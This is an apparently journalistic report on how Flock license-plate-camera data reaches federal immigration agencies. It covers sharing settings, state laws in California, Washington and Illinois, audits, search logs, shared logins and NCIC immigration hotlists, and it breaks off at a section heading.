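Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, called the study "full of inaccuracies and misconceptions" and said the company never shares customers' data without their authorization. If enrolling in National Lookup counts as authorization, his claim about data sharing can be true even for a department that did not know Border Patrol was among the participating agencies.

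The Washington logs are direct evidence that an immigration agency searched local cameras, and some of its users gave "immigration" as the reason. Phil Neff, one of the researchers, cautioned that they had not confirmed whether the searches were for immigration enforcement. Flock told Lakewood's police that Border Patrol's searches of their data were not for that purpose, but the police chief did not explain how the company knew. The purpose matters legally because the Keep Washington Working Act, a 2019 state law, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement.

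### California's ban on sharing outside the state

In California, the purpose of a federal search matters much less because the state's plate-reader law, SB 34, restricts who may receive the data. The law took effect on January 1, 2016. Under *Section 1798.90.55* (2015) of the California Civil Code, a public agency may not sell, share or transfer plate data "except to another public agency", and only as other law permits. The law doesn't treat storing data with a hosting company as sharing, so a police department may keep its records on Flock's system.

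The ban on federal access depends on what "public agency" means. The definition, which Van Pelt quotes in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*, covers the state, a city, a county, or an agency or subdivision of one of these. It doesn't mention the federal government or other states. Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded in an October 2023 bulletin that California police may not share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed this reading in its *Response to the Office of the Attorney General’s Information Bulletin* (2024).

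On this reading, a California department breaks the law by opening its cameras to a federal agency, even if the agency is looking for a kidnapper. The Illinois law, by contrast, restricts sharing for particular purposes and may not cover federal agencies at all. SB 34 does not prohibit California departments from sharing with each other for ordinary police work, although they must also have a usage and privacy policy (California Assembly, 2025). National Lookup is therefore a problem under state law, while Statewide Lookup may break only a department's own rules.

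### Mountain View's audit

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had its own rule that the police chief or a designee must approve every agency that wanted access, including agencies in California. On January 30, 2026, the city announced that an audit had found that the nationwide and statewide lookup settings were on without its knowledge.

National search was on in Mountain View from August 14, 2024, when the city's first camera went live, until some time that November. The setting exposed only that camera, at San Antonio and Charleston roads, because the city had no others yet. The second went up about six months later, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). If installation had gone to plan, the setting could have exposed many more.

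Statewide search stayed on much longer, until the police turned it off on January 5, 2026. The city said this affected 29 of its 30 cameras. It probably left out the 30th because that camera wasn't installed until January 16.

The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists the federal agencies that gained access through national search, including ATF offices in Kentucky and in Nashville, Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, an Air Force base in Ohio, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. The city said these agencies had "accessed" the camera's data, but it also said Flock had kept no records that could show whether any search returned a plate, so it is certain only that their searches covered the camera.

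The two ATF offices match the Louisville and Nashville trials on Flock Safety's list, both of which were running at the time. Louisville is in Kentucky, so the city had apparently named the same two offices before Flock added its list. The match suggests that Flock was letting federal trial accounts use National Lookup by 2024. Flock may therefore have been following its normal practice when it gave CBP access the following May, rather than making a special arrangement for Border Patrol.

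None of the other four agencies is on Flock's list of trials. Flock says its established federal customers include national parks and military bases, a description that fits the park and the two Air Force bases. The inspector general's office does not obviously fit, though the company gave only examples.

The city said ICE had not accessed the data, according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Federal agencies improperly accessed city's Flock camera data*. That is plausible, since HSI's trial did not begin until March 2025, and no DHS agency on Flock's list had an account during the three months when national search was on. But police in another state could still have searched on ICE's behalf. Mountain View's police redacted the reason field in the logs they released, so outsiders can't check for such a search. KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts* pointed out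 that the federal agencies that did search could also, in theory, have passed information to ICE.

Mountain View's national search is therefore evidence of what the setting allowed, but not of immigration enforcement. The statewide setting exposed far more data, including during most of 2025. The Mountain View Voice, a local news outlet, found that more than 250 California agencies the city had never approved ran roughly 600,000 searches that included its cameras between December 2024 and December 2025. The city had approved about 75 agencies.

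None of the searches the Voice described came from a federal account, but an officer in another California city could have run one for a federal agent. This was plausible because in-state agencies searched Santa Cruz's cameras more than 3,700 times citing immigration-related reasons, mostly "HSI", according to Lookout Santa Cruz. Mountain View police chief Mike Canfield said an initial review had found no reasons that "jumped off the page". The Voice asked the department to search the logs for "ICE," "immigration," "CBP" and six other terms, but the results were not ready when it published.

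Approved agencies could also pose a risk. The El Cajon police department, one of the 75, made about 7,000 searches that included Mountain View's cameras. Bonta was already suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View cut off El Cajon's access after the Voice asked about it.

### Who turned on the setting

Mountain View said in a January statement that Flock had turned on nationwide search without the police department's permission or knowledge, and called this "a system failure on Flock Safety's part." Flock replied that sharing settings "are always under the control of the agency", a statement also reported by Hassan (2026) in *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*.

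The police department's February report to the city council was less definite. It said that an administrator could turn either lookup on or off with a "single click", and that nobody from Flock had mentioned the features during setup or training. Flock's representatives could not say how the settings had been turned on, because the relevant logs did not exist when the cameras were installed. They also could not explain how national search had been turned off that November.

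Both settings were on from the first camera's first day, so they were probably on by default or somebody turned them on during setup. That fits the city's account better than an officer changing them later. It doesn't prove that Flock's staff turned them on, since the department's own administrators took part in the setup.

The police had ways to notice the sharing settings, whoever had turned them on. Flock Safety (2026) told California departments in a February 2026 email that customers could see their sharing settings at all times. Canfield said the department's regular audits had largely looked at its own officers' searches. The department told the council that it had also checked outside access at random intervals and found no violations, but it did not explain how those checks had missed hundreds of unapproved agencies. The department discovered those agencies only after the Voice requested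 the search records in July 2025.

Other California agencies had similar problems on different dates. In November 2025, Santa Cruz's police chief told the city council that somebody or something had activated a national search tool, and that Flock had said the resulting violations ended on February 11, 2025. Ventura County's sheriff had turned off National Lookup in June 2023, but an audit found that out-of-state agencies could search the county's data from February 19 to March 19, 2025. That access began eight days after Flock said Santa Cruz's violations had ended, so a single fault that Flock fixed everywhere in February is unlikely to explain both cases.

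Flock told Ventura County that a county administrator, a Flock employee or a software bug might have turned on the feature. The sheriff said an internal investigation ruled out a county administrator, and he called the episode "Flock's error" in his statement. The exposure may have ended when it did because Flock removed National Lookup for all California agencies in March 2025.

By March 2026, Flock no longer insisted that customers always controlled the setting. The company said in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) that some California networks had been "inadvertently accessible" to out-of-state agencies in 2025, and that in some cases it could not determine the cause because of gaps in its logging. It took "full accountability" and said it now logs every change to sharing settings. Flock also repeated that it does not share data without explicit permission,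 but it can't know that a customer gave permission if it can't tell whether the customer, an employee or a bug turned on the setting.

This uncertainty also applies to the Washington searches. Even if National Lookup was on in all ten departments, staff at some of them may not have chosen it. UWCHR found no record of who had checked the box, and the company's admission suggests that no such record exists for some departments.

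Ventura County's audit also includes evidence about immigration searches, which Mountain View's lacks. Out-of-state agencies ran just over 364,000 queries that covered the county's data during those four weeks, and the stated reason for 299 of them referred to immigration enforcement. That is less than 0.1 percent, but the count excludes any immigration search with a vague reason such as "investigation". Flock could not determine whether any of the queries matched the county's images.

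The sheriff said that both federal agencies and local police outside California ran the 299 queries, but did not name any of them. CBP's trial had not started. HSI's began on March 3, overlapped with the exposure for just over two weeks, and was the only DHS trial on Flock's list at the time. HSI is therefore the most likely source of the federal queries, although the Secret Service may also have had an account that spring. The log records the agency behind each query, so the sheriff's office could identify them all by releasing those 299 rows.

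## Searches run for ICE under local police accounts

Federal agents can also get plate data without their own account, either by asking a local officer to run a search or by signing in with a local police login. In both cases, the log lists only the local police department.

ICE was getting plate data from local officers before HSI had its trial account, and it continued to after the trial ended. According to Wilkins, Chad Marlow, a senior policy counselor at the ACLU, said in November 2026 that ICE got the data by simply asking state and local police. About three dozen members of Congress had written to ICE's acting director in late October to object to the practice. Earlier in October, Wolchek and Komer (2026) reported similar concerns about police around Detroit in *Metro Detroit police accused of using Flock cameras to help ICE*.

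### How a request becomes a search

A request may be no more than a short email. In November 2021, an HSI crime analyst based in Medford, Oregon, emailed an analyst at the city's police department with the subject line "LPR Check" and listed two license plates. The police analyst looked them up and sent back the details. She wrote that she had gone back only to January 1, 2019, and could check further. Researchers in Oregon obtained the emails through a records request, and 404 Media published them in *Emails Reveal the Casual Surveillance Alliance Between ICE and Local Police*.

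404 Media described this as a Flock search, but it may have been run on Vigilant, a rival system that a 2023 email shows Medford's police also used. The search covered nearly three years, and Flock usually stores data for only 30 days. On either system, a police employee with a valid login would have run the plates that the federal analyst supplied.

Medford police said that their cooperation with ICE complied with state and federal law and that the emails showed only one such lookup. They could not say before 404 Media's deadline whether the case involved immigration, because they would have had to retrieve the file.

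The emails came from a group of crime analysts who called themselves the Southern Oregon Analyst Group. Their thread included people from HSI, the FBI and the state police. In 2023 a Medford analyst offered to run plates for anyone in the group. The following year, the analyst who had helped HSI asked the agency's agent to check plates in the federal border-crossing database for a suspected sex crime. Because the analysts and agents were trading favors, they had little reason to ask each other for paperwork. Kelly Simon, legal director of the ACLU of Oregon, argued that federal agencies should get a warrant instead, which would require probable cause and limit what they could ask for.

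Federal agents can also send a request to many officers at once. In June 2025, agents from HSI and other agencies emailed police mailing lists asking for Flock searches, and officers from several jurisdictions in western Washington ran them. UWCHR's account relies on reporting by Rose Terse on the police-watchdog blog DivestSPD. According to Flock's dates, HSI's own account had closed on May 1, so its agents would have needed someone else's to run searches.

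Task force officers are local police who work inside a federal unit. They may keep their department's Flock login, so some hardly need to be asked to run a search. In other places, an employee handles the requests as a regular duty. The sheriff's office in Warren County, Virginia, ran more immigration-related searches than any other agency in the state, according to WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025), which drew on logs from two Virginia communities. A captain there said that the office's intelligence analyst worked closely with federal agencies and that the requests would have come through them. The captain said the office stopped sharing the data when a new state law took effect on July 1, 2025.

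The last step, passing on the result, happens outside Flock's system, and the search logs have no field for recording it. In April 2026, police in Richmond, Virginia, announced that an audit had found that a sergeant had shared plate data on a single vehicle to help with a homicide investigation. According to WTVR (2026), the police said the investigation was unrelated to immigration, but Chief Rick Edwards said officers may not share even one vehicle's data with federal partners or out-of-state agencies.

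### The Danville log

The first large body of evidence about these searches came from Danville, a small city in eastern Illinois. Researchers who wished to stay anonymous requested the city's Network Audit and gave it to 404 Media, which published its analysis on May 27, 2025. The log covered June 1, 2024, to May 5, 2025, and contained millions of searches by agencies across the country. The researchers found more than 4,000 searches with immigration keywords in the reason field (Koebler, 2025, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*).

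The reasons officers typed for their searches included "immigration", "illegal immigration", "ICE" and "ICE WARRANT". Some wrote "ICE+ERO", referring to the ICE branch that carries out deportations. Searches mentioning ICE appeared under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but every search with "immigration" as the reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

On March 6, 2025, Dallas police ran a series of "ICE+ERO" searches that each covered 6,674 networks and 77,771 devices. The department would not discuss them with Koebler. It later told a Texas news site that under General Order 315.04 it "does not enforce immigration laws." That may be true despite the searches, since an officer can look up a plate for ICE and leave the arrest to ICE.

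The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* found that the log recorded 91 relevant searches by Texas agencies in the last seven months of 2024, nearly 70 percent of them for HSI. It found 216 in roughly the first four months of 2025, of which 180 were logged with immigration reasons. Houston police ran 109 of these and the Texas Department of Public Safety ran 50.

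Those figures average about nine HSI searches a month in 2024 and eight a month in early 2025. Searches with other reasons, mostly immigration, rose from about four a month to more than 40. So the growth in Texas did not come from HSI's traditional criminal cases, unless officers had begun to label those cases differently. The log also excludes any Texas search that did not cover Danville's cameras.

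Police ran some of the 4,000 searches at the request of federal agencies and some as informal favors, while others only had a possible immigration purpose. Koebler did not claim that ICE had asked for all of them. The log doesn't show which searches were which, so 404 Media contacted the departments.

Their answers confirmed that local officers were running searches on behalf of federal agents, but several agencies denied that immigration was the reason. The deputy chief in Glencoe, a Chicago suburb, said one search followed an informal request from HSI about a different kind of crime. Police in nearby Evanston said they had helped HSI catch a member of a nationwide retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol had entered "immigration" as the reason for a search connected to a traffic stop that, according to its spokesperson, showed signs of possible human trafficking. The other agencies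 that had given "immigration" as their reason did not reply.

The Illinois departments had a legal incentive to answer as they did, because state law restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Their answers could still be true, since HSI could plausibly investigate a theft ring, and an officer in a hurry may well type the agency's name instead of the crime. A keyword count can therefore overstate the number of immigration searches.

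The log recorded other agencies' searches of Danville's cameras, and Koebler had confirmed several of them with the departments that ran them. Danville's police chief, Chris Yates, said the data did not show Danville's own officers searching for ICE, which nobody had alleged. The mayor said that "what is being alleged is not happening." Yates did not respond to questions about the searches Koebler had confirmed.

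These searches also fit the wording of the Illinois law much better than CBP's do, because Houston, unlike CBP, is a local jurisdiction.

### Searches for ICE in Washington State

On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with "ICE" as the reason. Each looked back a little over 24 hours, so the user was probably trying to find a car's current location. The sheriff's log shows that the query went to 89 networks but doesn't list them. UWCHR found the searches in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies, including the police in Auburn, Renton and Wenatchee.

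The Keep Washington Working Act applies to all of these agencies and keeps local resources out of civil immigration enforcement. According to the text quoted by RANGE Media, it also bars state and local police from giving federal immigration authorities "nonpublicly available personal information" in "a noncriminal matter", unless state or federal law requires it. Records of when and where a car traveled seem to qualify as such information, at least when the police know whose car it is.

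UWCHR concluded that the Yakima County searches almost certainly broke this law, because immigration enforcement is ICE's main function. That is a reasonable reading when the only reason given is "ICE", but the word could also refer to an HSI agent with a criminal case, which the Act allows the police to help with. The log also doesn't show whether the search found the car or whether anybody told ICE.

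The ten other agencies had only left their sharing settings on. Flock's system answered the query automatically, and the data went to a Washington sheriff's office, a lawful recipient. Whether state law protected drivers in Renton therefore depended on what one employee in Yakima County did with the results. A department that shares only within Washington still faces this risk. The searches did not reach every agency, as they do not appear in the logs from Mount Vernon and Olympia, which cover that day.

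UWCHR found a few other searches that Washington police had apparently run for HSI. The table sets them beside the one for ICE.

| Agency | Date in 2025 | Reason entered | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakima County sheriff | May 23 (two searches) | "ICE" | 89 |
| Kent police | January 30 and July 24 | "HSI assist" | Its own and at least four others each time |
| Renton police | May 13 (three searches) | The name of a special agent | 2 |
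| Richland police | April 17 (two searches) | "HSI Investigation – Intel" | 1 and 82 |

The researchers used news reports and court documents to match the name in Renton's log to an HSI agent. Kent's July search reached Mount Vernon, which had otherwise avoided immigration-related searches, and put some of that city's data within HSI's reach.

UWCHR removed one entry from its original list. A SeaTac officer had given "bp" as a reason in January 2025, and the researchers suspected it meant Border Patrol. The city later told them it stood for Bellevue Police, though UWCHR noted that it could not verify that explanation either.

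Spokane County's sheriff, John Nowels, defends running searches for federal agencies in criminal cases. He told RANGE Media that his office will look up plates for HSI in a human trafficking case, or for the Marshals Service when it is after a fugitive, but not for "civil detainers" (requests to hold someone for deportation). This policy is close to the line the Act draws, but outsiders can't verify that his office follows it. RANGE Media found at least 167 searches by Nowels's employees for ATF, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Marshals Service, and only one had a case number.

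Spokane County's log also contained more than 700 searches by outside agencies that gave only "ICE" as the reason. Most came from police in Florida, Georgia and Texas, who are not bound by Washington's law.

### Florida's wildlife officers and the 287(g) program

In some states, helping ICE is part of an officer's job. State and local police normally have no authority to enforce immigration law, but Section 287(g) of the federal Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE sign agreements with their agencies that allow officers to do some immigration work after training. In January 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to extend that authority to qualified local officials. In August, Governor Ron DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 officers of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, who usually handle matters such as endangered species and boating accidents.

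By January 2026 the wildlife officers were searching Flock cameras across the country. That month's Network Audit for Ball State University in Indiana listed 38 immigration searches by the commission, each covering more than 5,000 networks. David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports, obtained the log and gave it to 404 Media, which reported the finding in *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

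The reasons in this log are clearer than those in Danville's, probably because Flock had started to require a standard offense type the month before. The wildlife officers labeled some searches "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." and others "Immigration (criminal) - I.C.E." The explanation that Glencoe and Evanston gave is unlikely to apply to the civil searches, since the officer chose a category that excludes crime.

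Other agencies in the log also ran immigration searches that January. They included the Texas Department of Public Safety, the Nebraska State Patrol, the Tennessee Highway Patrol, Mississippi's public safety department, forces in Grant and Lake counties in Indiana, and three local forces in Florida.

Under a 287(g) agreement, ICE delegates some of its powers to trained local officers, who might not need a request from a federal agent to look up a plate for a deportation case. An officer who runs the same search without an agreement is helping ICE voluntarily, which some states permit and others forbid. Where an agreement is in place and state law allows or requires cooperation, these searches are as routine as searches for stolen cars.

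The agreement does not change the law where the camera is located. A city in a state that forbids its police to help with deportations can't apply that rule to a Florida wildlife officer, even though it has let the officer search its cameras. Boulder's police chief assured council members in February 2025 that city policy barred the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement. The department later acknowledged to Boulder Reporting Lab that it could not speak for how other agencies used Flock.

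DeSantis presented the enrollment as a model for other states and said it would make deportations more efficient and communities safer. His office told 404 Media that all of Florida's state law enforcement agencies have 287(g) agreements, and that it was not unusual for wildlife officers to work with ICE. Flock says that customers decide for themselves whether to cooperate where it is legal, and that its product blocks such searches where it isn't.

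Neither argument answers the objection of cities that never expected to take part. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, doubted that many of them had considered the Florida wildlife commission when they debated whether to buy Flock cameras. He thinks the growth of 287(g) has made the question of federal agencies' access "almost moot". He is right about cities that have shut out only federal accounts, but he overstates the point slightly, since a city can still shut out the wildlife officers by leaving National Lookup.

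Refusing to share Flock data with 287(g) agencies doesn't prevent other agencies from searching it for ICE. The City of Richmond now bars its police from sharing Flock data with any Virginia jurisdiction that has signed a 287(g) agreement. This rule would not have covered Warren County, which had not signed one when it ran its searches for federal immigration authorities. Chris Kaiser, policy director of the ACLU in Virginia, told WHRO that people often wrongly assume an agency without an agreement is not helping ICE. By August 2026, police in more than 2,300 departments were assisting ICE in some way, which can include sharing Flock data, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026).

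Charlottesville, Virginia, went further and closed its system to everyone else, and in return its officers gave up searching anyone else's cameras. The city's police chief, Michael Kochis, made the change after learning that other departments in the state were running searches for ICE. He did not think they were trying to hide it.

### Federal agents using local logins

A federal agent with a local police login can search without asking anyone, so only an admission or an internal investigation can establish who ran the searches. Four departments have acknowledged that federal agents searched this way or have released records that confirm it.

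An ATF agent used a Loveland, Colorado, police account to run searches for ICE. Tingley (2026) counted 26 ICE-related searches between April 3 and April 25, 2025, in a fact-check for the Colorado Sun. Loveland later admitted to sharing its access with a federal agent who was searching on ICE's behalf, according to ACLU of Colorado's *Coalition of Civil Rights and Advocacy Organizations Deeply Concerned* (2025). The same statement, which relies on Denver's audit logs, attributes the searches to Loveland's police, as would anyone who read the log without knowing about the admission.

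The agent could also search Denver's cameras through Loveland's account. Denver withdrew from the nationwide network on April 8 but kept sharing with other Colorado departments, so the agent still had access for at least two more weeks. Colorado law bars police from sharing personal information with federal immigration enforcement. Loveland could argue that ATF is not an immigration agency, but that argument is weak if the agent was searching on ICE's behalf.

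Denver eventually cut off Loveland's access. Boulder Reporting Lab links that decision to the ATF searches, while the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, summarizing 9NEWS, links it to Loveland's sharing with Border Patrol. The two disclosures came close together, and Denver may have been responding to both.

Richmond's case is the best documented because the city published a chronology. On February 7, 2025, an ATF analyst asked the police department for access to its plate readers to help with investigations in and around the city. The program's administrator agreed, so the analyst was not using a borrowed password. Chief Edwards said he would have refused if ATF had formally requested access for immigration enforcement.

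ATF was not doing immigration work when the analyst applied. Its mission changed in March, according to the City of Richmond's *ATF Access to RPD License Plate Readers Terminated* (2025), and that month the analyst searched for four people who had escaped from an ICE detention center in Farmville, Virginia. In total, the analyst looked up 49 plates and received more than 400 results, over a quarter of them related to the escape. Such figures are rare because Flock's audits don't record results. The city attributed 35 of the plates to ATF's usual firearms and violent crime cases and the other 14 to HSI cases involving immigration enforcement.

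ATF disputed part of this, saying that every query had concerned criminal activity and that a possible residency violation might explain the use of "ICE" in one instance. It also said that the people in the 14 immigration cases had committed a crime or had a criminal background. The two accounts may describe the same searches, because the government can bring a civil case to deport a person with a criminal record. ATF added that no arrest had resulted solely from the analyst's searches.

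On June 11, Flock alerted Richmond that two of the analyst's searches of Illinois data had included "ICE" in the query. A new administrator had taken over by then and ended the analyst's access within five minutes of discovering it. An audit found no other outside users. The city did not announce this until July 10, about a week after a reporter asked why searches by Richmond's police were marked "ICE". It has since barred all federal agencies from its plate-reader system.

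In August 2025 two House Democrats cited the Richmond case when they opened an investigation of Flock. They asked the company to account for every National Lookup search that mentioned "abortion," "ICE" or "CBP", according to *Ranking Members Krishnamoorthi and Garcia Demand Accountability from Flock Group Inc* (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2025). That request would not cover a search like the one under a police account in Palos Heights, a Chicago suburb, in which the user typed "immigration violation".

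That search was in the Danville log. When Koebler asked about it in May 2025, police chief Mike Yott knew only that it had come from the account of an officer on a DEA task force. Yott suggested that the search might have been poorly worded and part of a narcotics or fugitive case. Records later showed that a DEA agent had run it in late January with the officer's password and without the officer's knowledge, according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. The article credits the news outlet Unraveled with first reporting the details.

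RANGE Media reported that the officer gave the agent the login. Both accounts could be accurate if the officer had shared the password for drug cases and did not know about this search. The password has since changed, but a new one would not have prevented another such search if the officer had shared it too. Flock did not require a second check at login, as Wyden's office had pointed out.

The largest known case came in 2026. An officer in Savannah, Georgia, gave her Flock username and password to her husband, an ICE agent who had no Flock account through DHS. He used them to run hundreds of searches for people ICE wanted to find, according to internal records described in *Cop Fired for Letting Her ICE Agent Husband Use Her Flock Login* (Torpey, 2026). *Georgia leaders react after officer fired for sharing Flock access* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports that investigators attributed almost 1,000 searches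 to her login between January and July. If the husband ran them all, he made more than twice as many searches as Flock estimated for the HSI and CBP trials combined.

Georgia law appears to allow Savannah's police to share plate data with ICE, but the department had chosen not to, and use of the officer's login bypassed that decision. The Savannah Police Department opened an internal investigation on July 27, after a review of system activity found suspicious searches by six employees, including some searches about relatives and acquaintances. The department fired all six, four officers and two civilians, and referred their cases to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation for criminal review.

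## Alerts from the federal immigration watch list

Police can also find a car for ICE without running a search or hearing from a federal agent. Flock's software compares every plate its cameras read with hotlists, and one list a department can turn on contains plates ICE has linked to people it is looking for. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, released records showing that some departments had turned this list on. One of them, in Sparks, Nevada, publicly says it prohibits using its Flock cameras for immigration enforcement.

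### How ICE's plates reach a local camera

A department can create its own hotlist, but the main national list comes from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), NCIC has more than 18 million records in 22 files, 15 covering people and seven covering property, such as stolen cars. The FBI extracts license plates from both kinds of file, refreshes the list twice a day and sends it to police agencies. In Washington State, local departments get it through a State Patrol database, according to the University of Washington. Flock Safety's *The Hotlist* (2023) mentions daily updates, so a plate that ICE adds one morning may not trigger alerts until the next day.

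Flock's software divides the NCIC list into topics, such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person", which a department's administrator picks from a drop-down menu. One topic is "Immigration Violator", which is also the name of an NCIC file.

Under the chapter *Immigration Violator File* (2026) in the FBI's operating manual, only ICE may add, change or delete a record in that file. ICE's Law Enforcement Support Center assigns each person to one of three categories. Flock told the EFF by email that local agencies add and remove plates on the NCIC list, which is wrong for this file.

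| Category | Who is in it | Basis of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Deported Felon | People deported after convictions for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes | The earlier conviction and deportation |
| Absconder | People who have stayed in the country despite a warrant for their removal | A civil warrant |
| NSEERS | People who did not comply with a national security registration program | A civil warrant |

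The file is a list of people, and many of its records may have no plate. ICE may add a plate if it has reasonable grounds to believe the person "may be operating" a particular vehicle. The person does not have to own the vehicle, so the plate could belong to a relative's car or an employer's van.

A plate stays in the file for the year it was entered plus four more, while the person's record has no expiry date. Someone who buys a used car with its old plates could therefore trigger alerts meant for the previous driver. The manual also requires ICE to leave the warrant date blank, so an officer can see when ICE entered the record but not when it issued the warrant. Lindsay Nash, who co-directs an immigration clinic at the Cardozo School of Law, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that a warrant's presence in NCIC does not mean it is still valid, and that there have been many errors.

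ICE greatly expanded its use of NCIC in early 2025. It entered more than 700,000 administrative (civil) warrants that February, according to The Texas Tribune. ICE would not directly confirm an increase to NPR (2025), and DHS did not answer the Tribune's question about the current total. Cameras can match only the records that include a license plate, and the number of those is also unknown.

### Which departments had the topic turned on

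Many departments say on their transparency portals that they use NCIC, but not which topics they have selected. The EFF therefore filed dozens of public-records requests for those settings. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026), published on June 25, reports the results from the thirteen agencies that had responded by then. Some had the immigration topic on, while others used the NCIC list with that topic off, so a department can get alerts for stolen cars without also looking for people ICE wants.

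Thirteen agencies are far too few for a national estimate, and the EFF did not choose them at random. Some departments also refused to answer, including those in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio.

In Sparks, the setting conflicts with the police department's published policy. The Sparks Police Department's *Transparency Portal* (2025), last updated that November, lists immigration enforcement first among its prohibited uses. It also lists NCIC as a source of hotlists but doesn't specify the topics, so a resident who read the whole page would have had no reason to suspect a conflict. Maass reports no explanation from the department, and the setting alone doesn't show whether someone chose the topic deliberately or selected every topic on the menu.

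Maass argues that using this hotlist is immigration enforcement. He is right about the Absconder records, which help police find people the government wants to deport under a civil order. The argument is weaker for the Deported Felon records, because returning without permission after deportation is a federal crime, and a police chief could reasonably want to know that a convicted arms trafficker had come back to town. But Flock's menu appears to offer the whole file as one topic, so a department that wants alerts about convicted traffickers also gets them about people who have only a removal order.

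Flock's menu lets departments leave out the Immigration Violator File, a choice they don't have when they query NCIC themselves. When an officer checks a driver's name for warrants, NCIC automatically searches that file too, and the manual provides no way to exclude it.

### From a passing car to a police decision

Suppose ICE enters a record for a man who stayed in the country after an immigration judge ordered him removed, and adds the plate of a pickup it thinks he drives. The FBI includes the plate in its next update. Days later, the pickup passes a Flock camera in a city whose police have immigration alerts turned on. The software matches the plate and alerts the department.

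The camera may belong to a private customer, such as a homeowners' association, that shares its data with the police. Flock says that businesses and private communities have no access to NCIC, so the customer might not know that its camera triggered an immigration alert.

Police departments often have someone watching for alerts. One *Dispatch Manual* (2024) requires dispatchers to log in to Flock and monitor it on every shift. In Sparks, an employee must verify a match before officers act on it, which should catch misread plates. An officer can then query the plate in NCIC and get the person's full record, including name, description and immigration category. The record comes with a warning against acting on it alone. The Congressional Research Service likewise says a plate match does not give an officer probable cause for an arrest, and the officer must first confirm that the information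 is accurate and current.

Flock says ICE does not receive the alert. The company told the EFF that the FBI doesn't either: "Once the list leaves the FBI, they do not see any agency alerts." By this account, ICE would learn that the pickup had passed only if someone at the police department told it.

The officer's follow-up query might be an exception, because it goes to the FBI's system instead of Flock's. An agency with an investigative interest in an NCIC record can ask to be notified of every hit on it. If a federal office had made such a request for the man's record, the query could alert that office before anyone made a phone call. It is not known how often federal agencies use this feature for immigration records.

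The manual requires the police to call ICE only when they know where the person is and he appears to match the record. ICE then confirms his status and gives directions about arrest or detention. A camera alert locates the pickup but doesn't identify the driver, so the duty to call probably begins only after an officer has stopped the pickup and identified him.

An officer may want to call sooner, but state law can restrict that. In Washington, for example, calling to report the pickup's location would probably violate the Keep Washington Working Act if the man's record was based only on a civil warrant.

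### Civil and criminal warrants

A local officer's authority to act on an alert depends largely on the kind of warrant behind it. A judge approves a criminal arrest warrant after finding probable cause that the person committed a crime, and police can generally act on it. ICE issues administrative warrants without a judge's approval, for immigration violations that are mostly civil offenses.

These warrants come in two forms. Form I-205 requires a final deportation order, usually from an immigration court, which is part of the Justice Department. Form I-200 covers people whom ICE suspects of a violation, including some with pending cases. DHS told The Texas Tribune that everyone it serves with "administrative warrants/I-205s" has had full due process and a final order of removal. That defense applies only to the I-205, because the I-200 doesn't require a final order. DHS added that the officers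 who issue the warrants have found probable cause, but those officers work for DHS, the same department that seeks the arrests.

An ICE warrant directs federal immigration officers to arrest the person it names. It gives local police no authority to seize that person, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC, 2026). The guidance for police in *Immigration Enforcement Addendum* (2025) is the same, except for agencies with a 287(g) agreement or a similar arrangement. One type of 287(g) agreement allows officers to serve ICE warrants only on people already in their jails, so it would not cover a patrol officer who gets an alert about a passing car. Another, the task force model, allows officers to ask about immigration status during ordinary police work.

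An officer without such authority may still have other grounds for stopping the pickup, such as speeding, but the stop can't last indefinitely. Michael Kagan, who directs an immigration clinic at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told the Tribune that people commonly understand a stop based on reasonable suspicion to last about 20 minutes, and that holding someone longer often requires probable cause. If the nearest ICE agents are an hour away, the officer may have to let the man go before they arrive.

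An officer who treats an immigration alert like one for a stolen car could expose the department to a lawsuit. When an officer calls about an NCIC record, ICE may respond by issuing a detainer, a request to hold someone. NPR reported that people had sued counties for millions of dollars over arrests based only on an ICE detainer.

Texas shows how much the rules can vary within one state. In April 2026, Governor Greg Abbott threatened to withhold public safety money from Houston, Dallas and Austin over their policies on ICE warrants, and all three cities changed them:

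- Houston removed a statement that an administrative warrant alone does not justify a stop or a longer detention. The city's attorney said the revisions made no material difference, while civil rights groups called them a "backdoor repeal".
- Dallas removed its ban on prolonging a stop until ICE agents could arrive, but its officers still may not stop people solely to determine their immigration status.
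- Austin told officers to contact ICE about a warrant "when operationally feasible". It kept its ban on arresting or detaining anyone solely because of an administrative warrant.

These rules cover encounters between officers and people with ICE warrants, however those encounters begin, but not whether a department should have the Flock topic turned on. A Texas city that turned it off might have to defend that choice, because a 2017 state law bars local policies that prohibit or materially limit immigration enforcement.

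### Why the search logs miss these alerts

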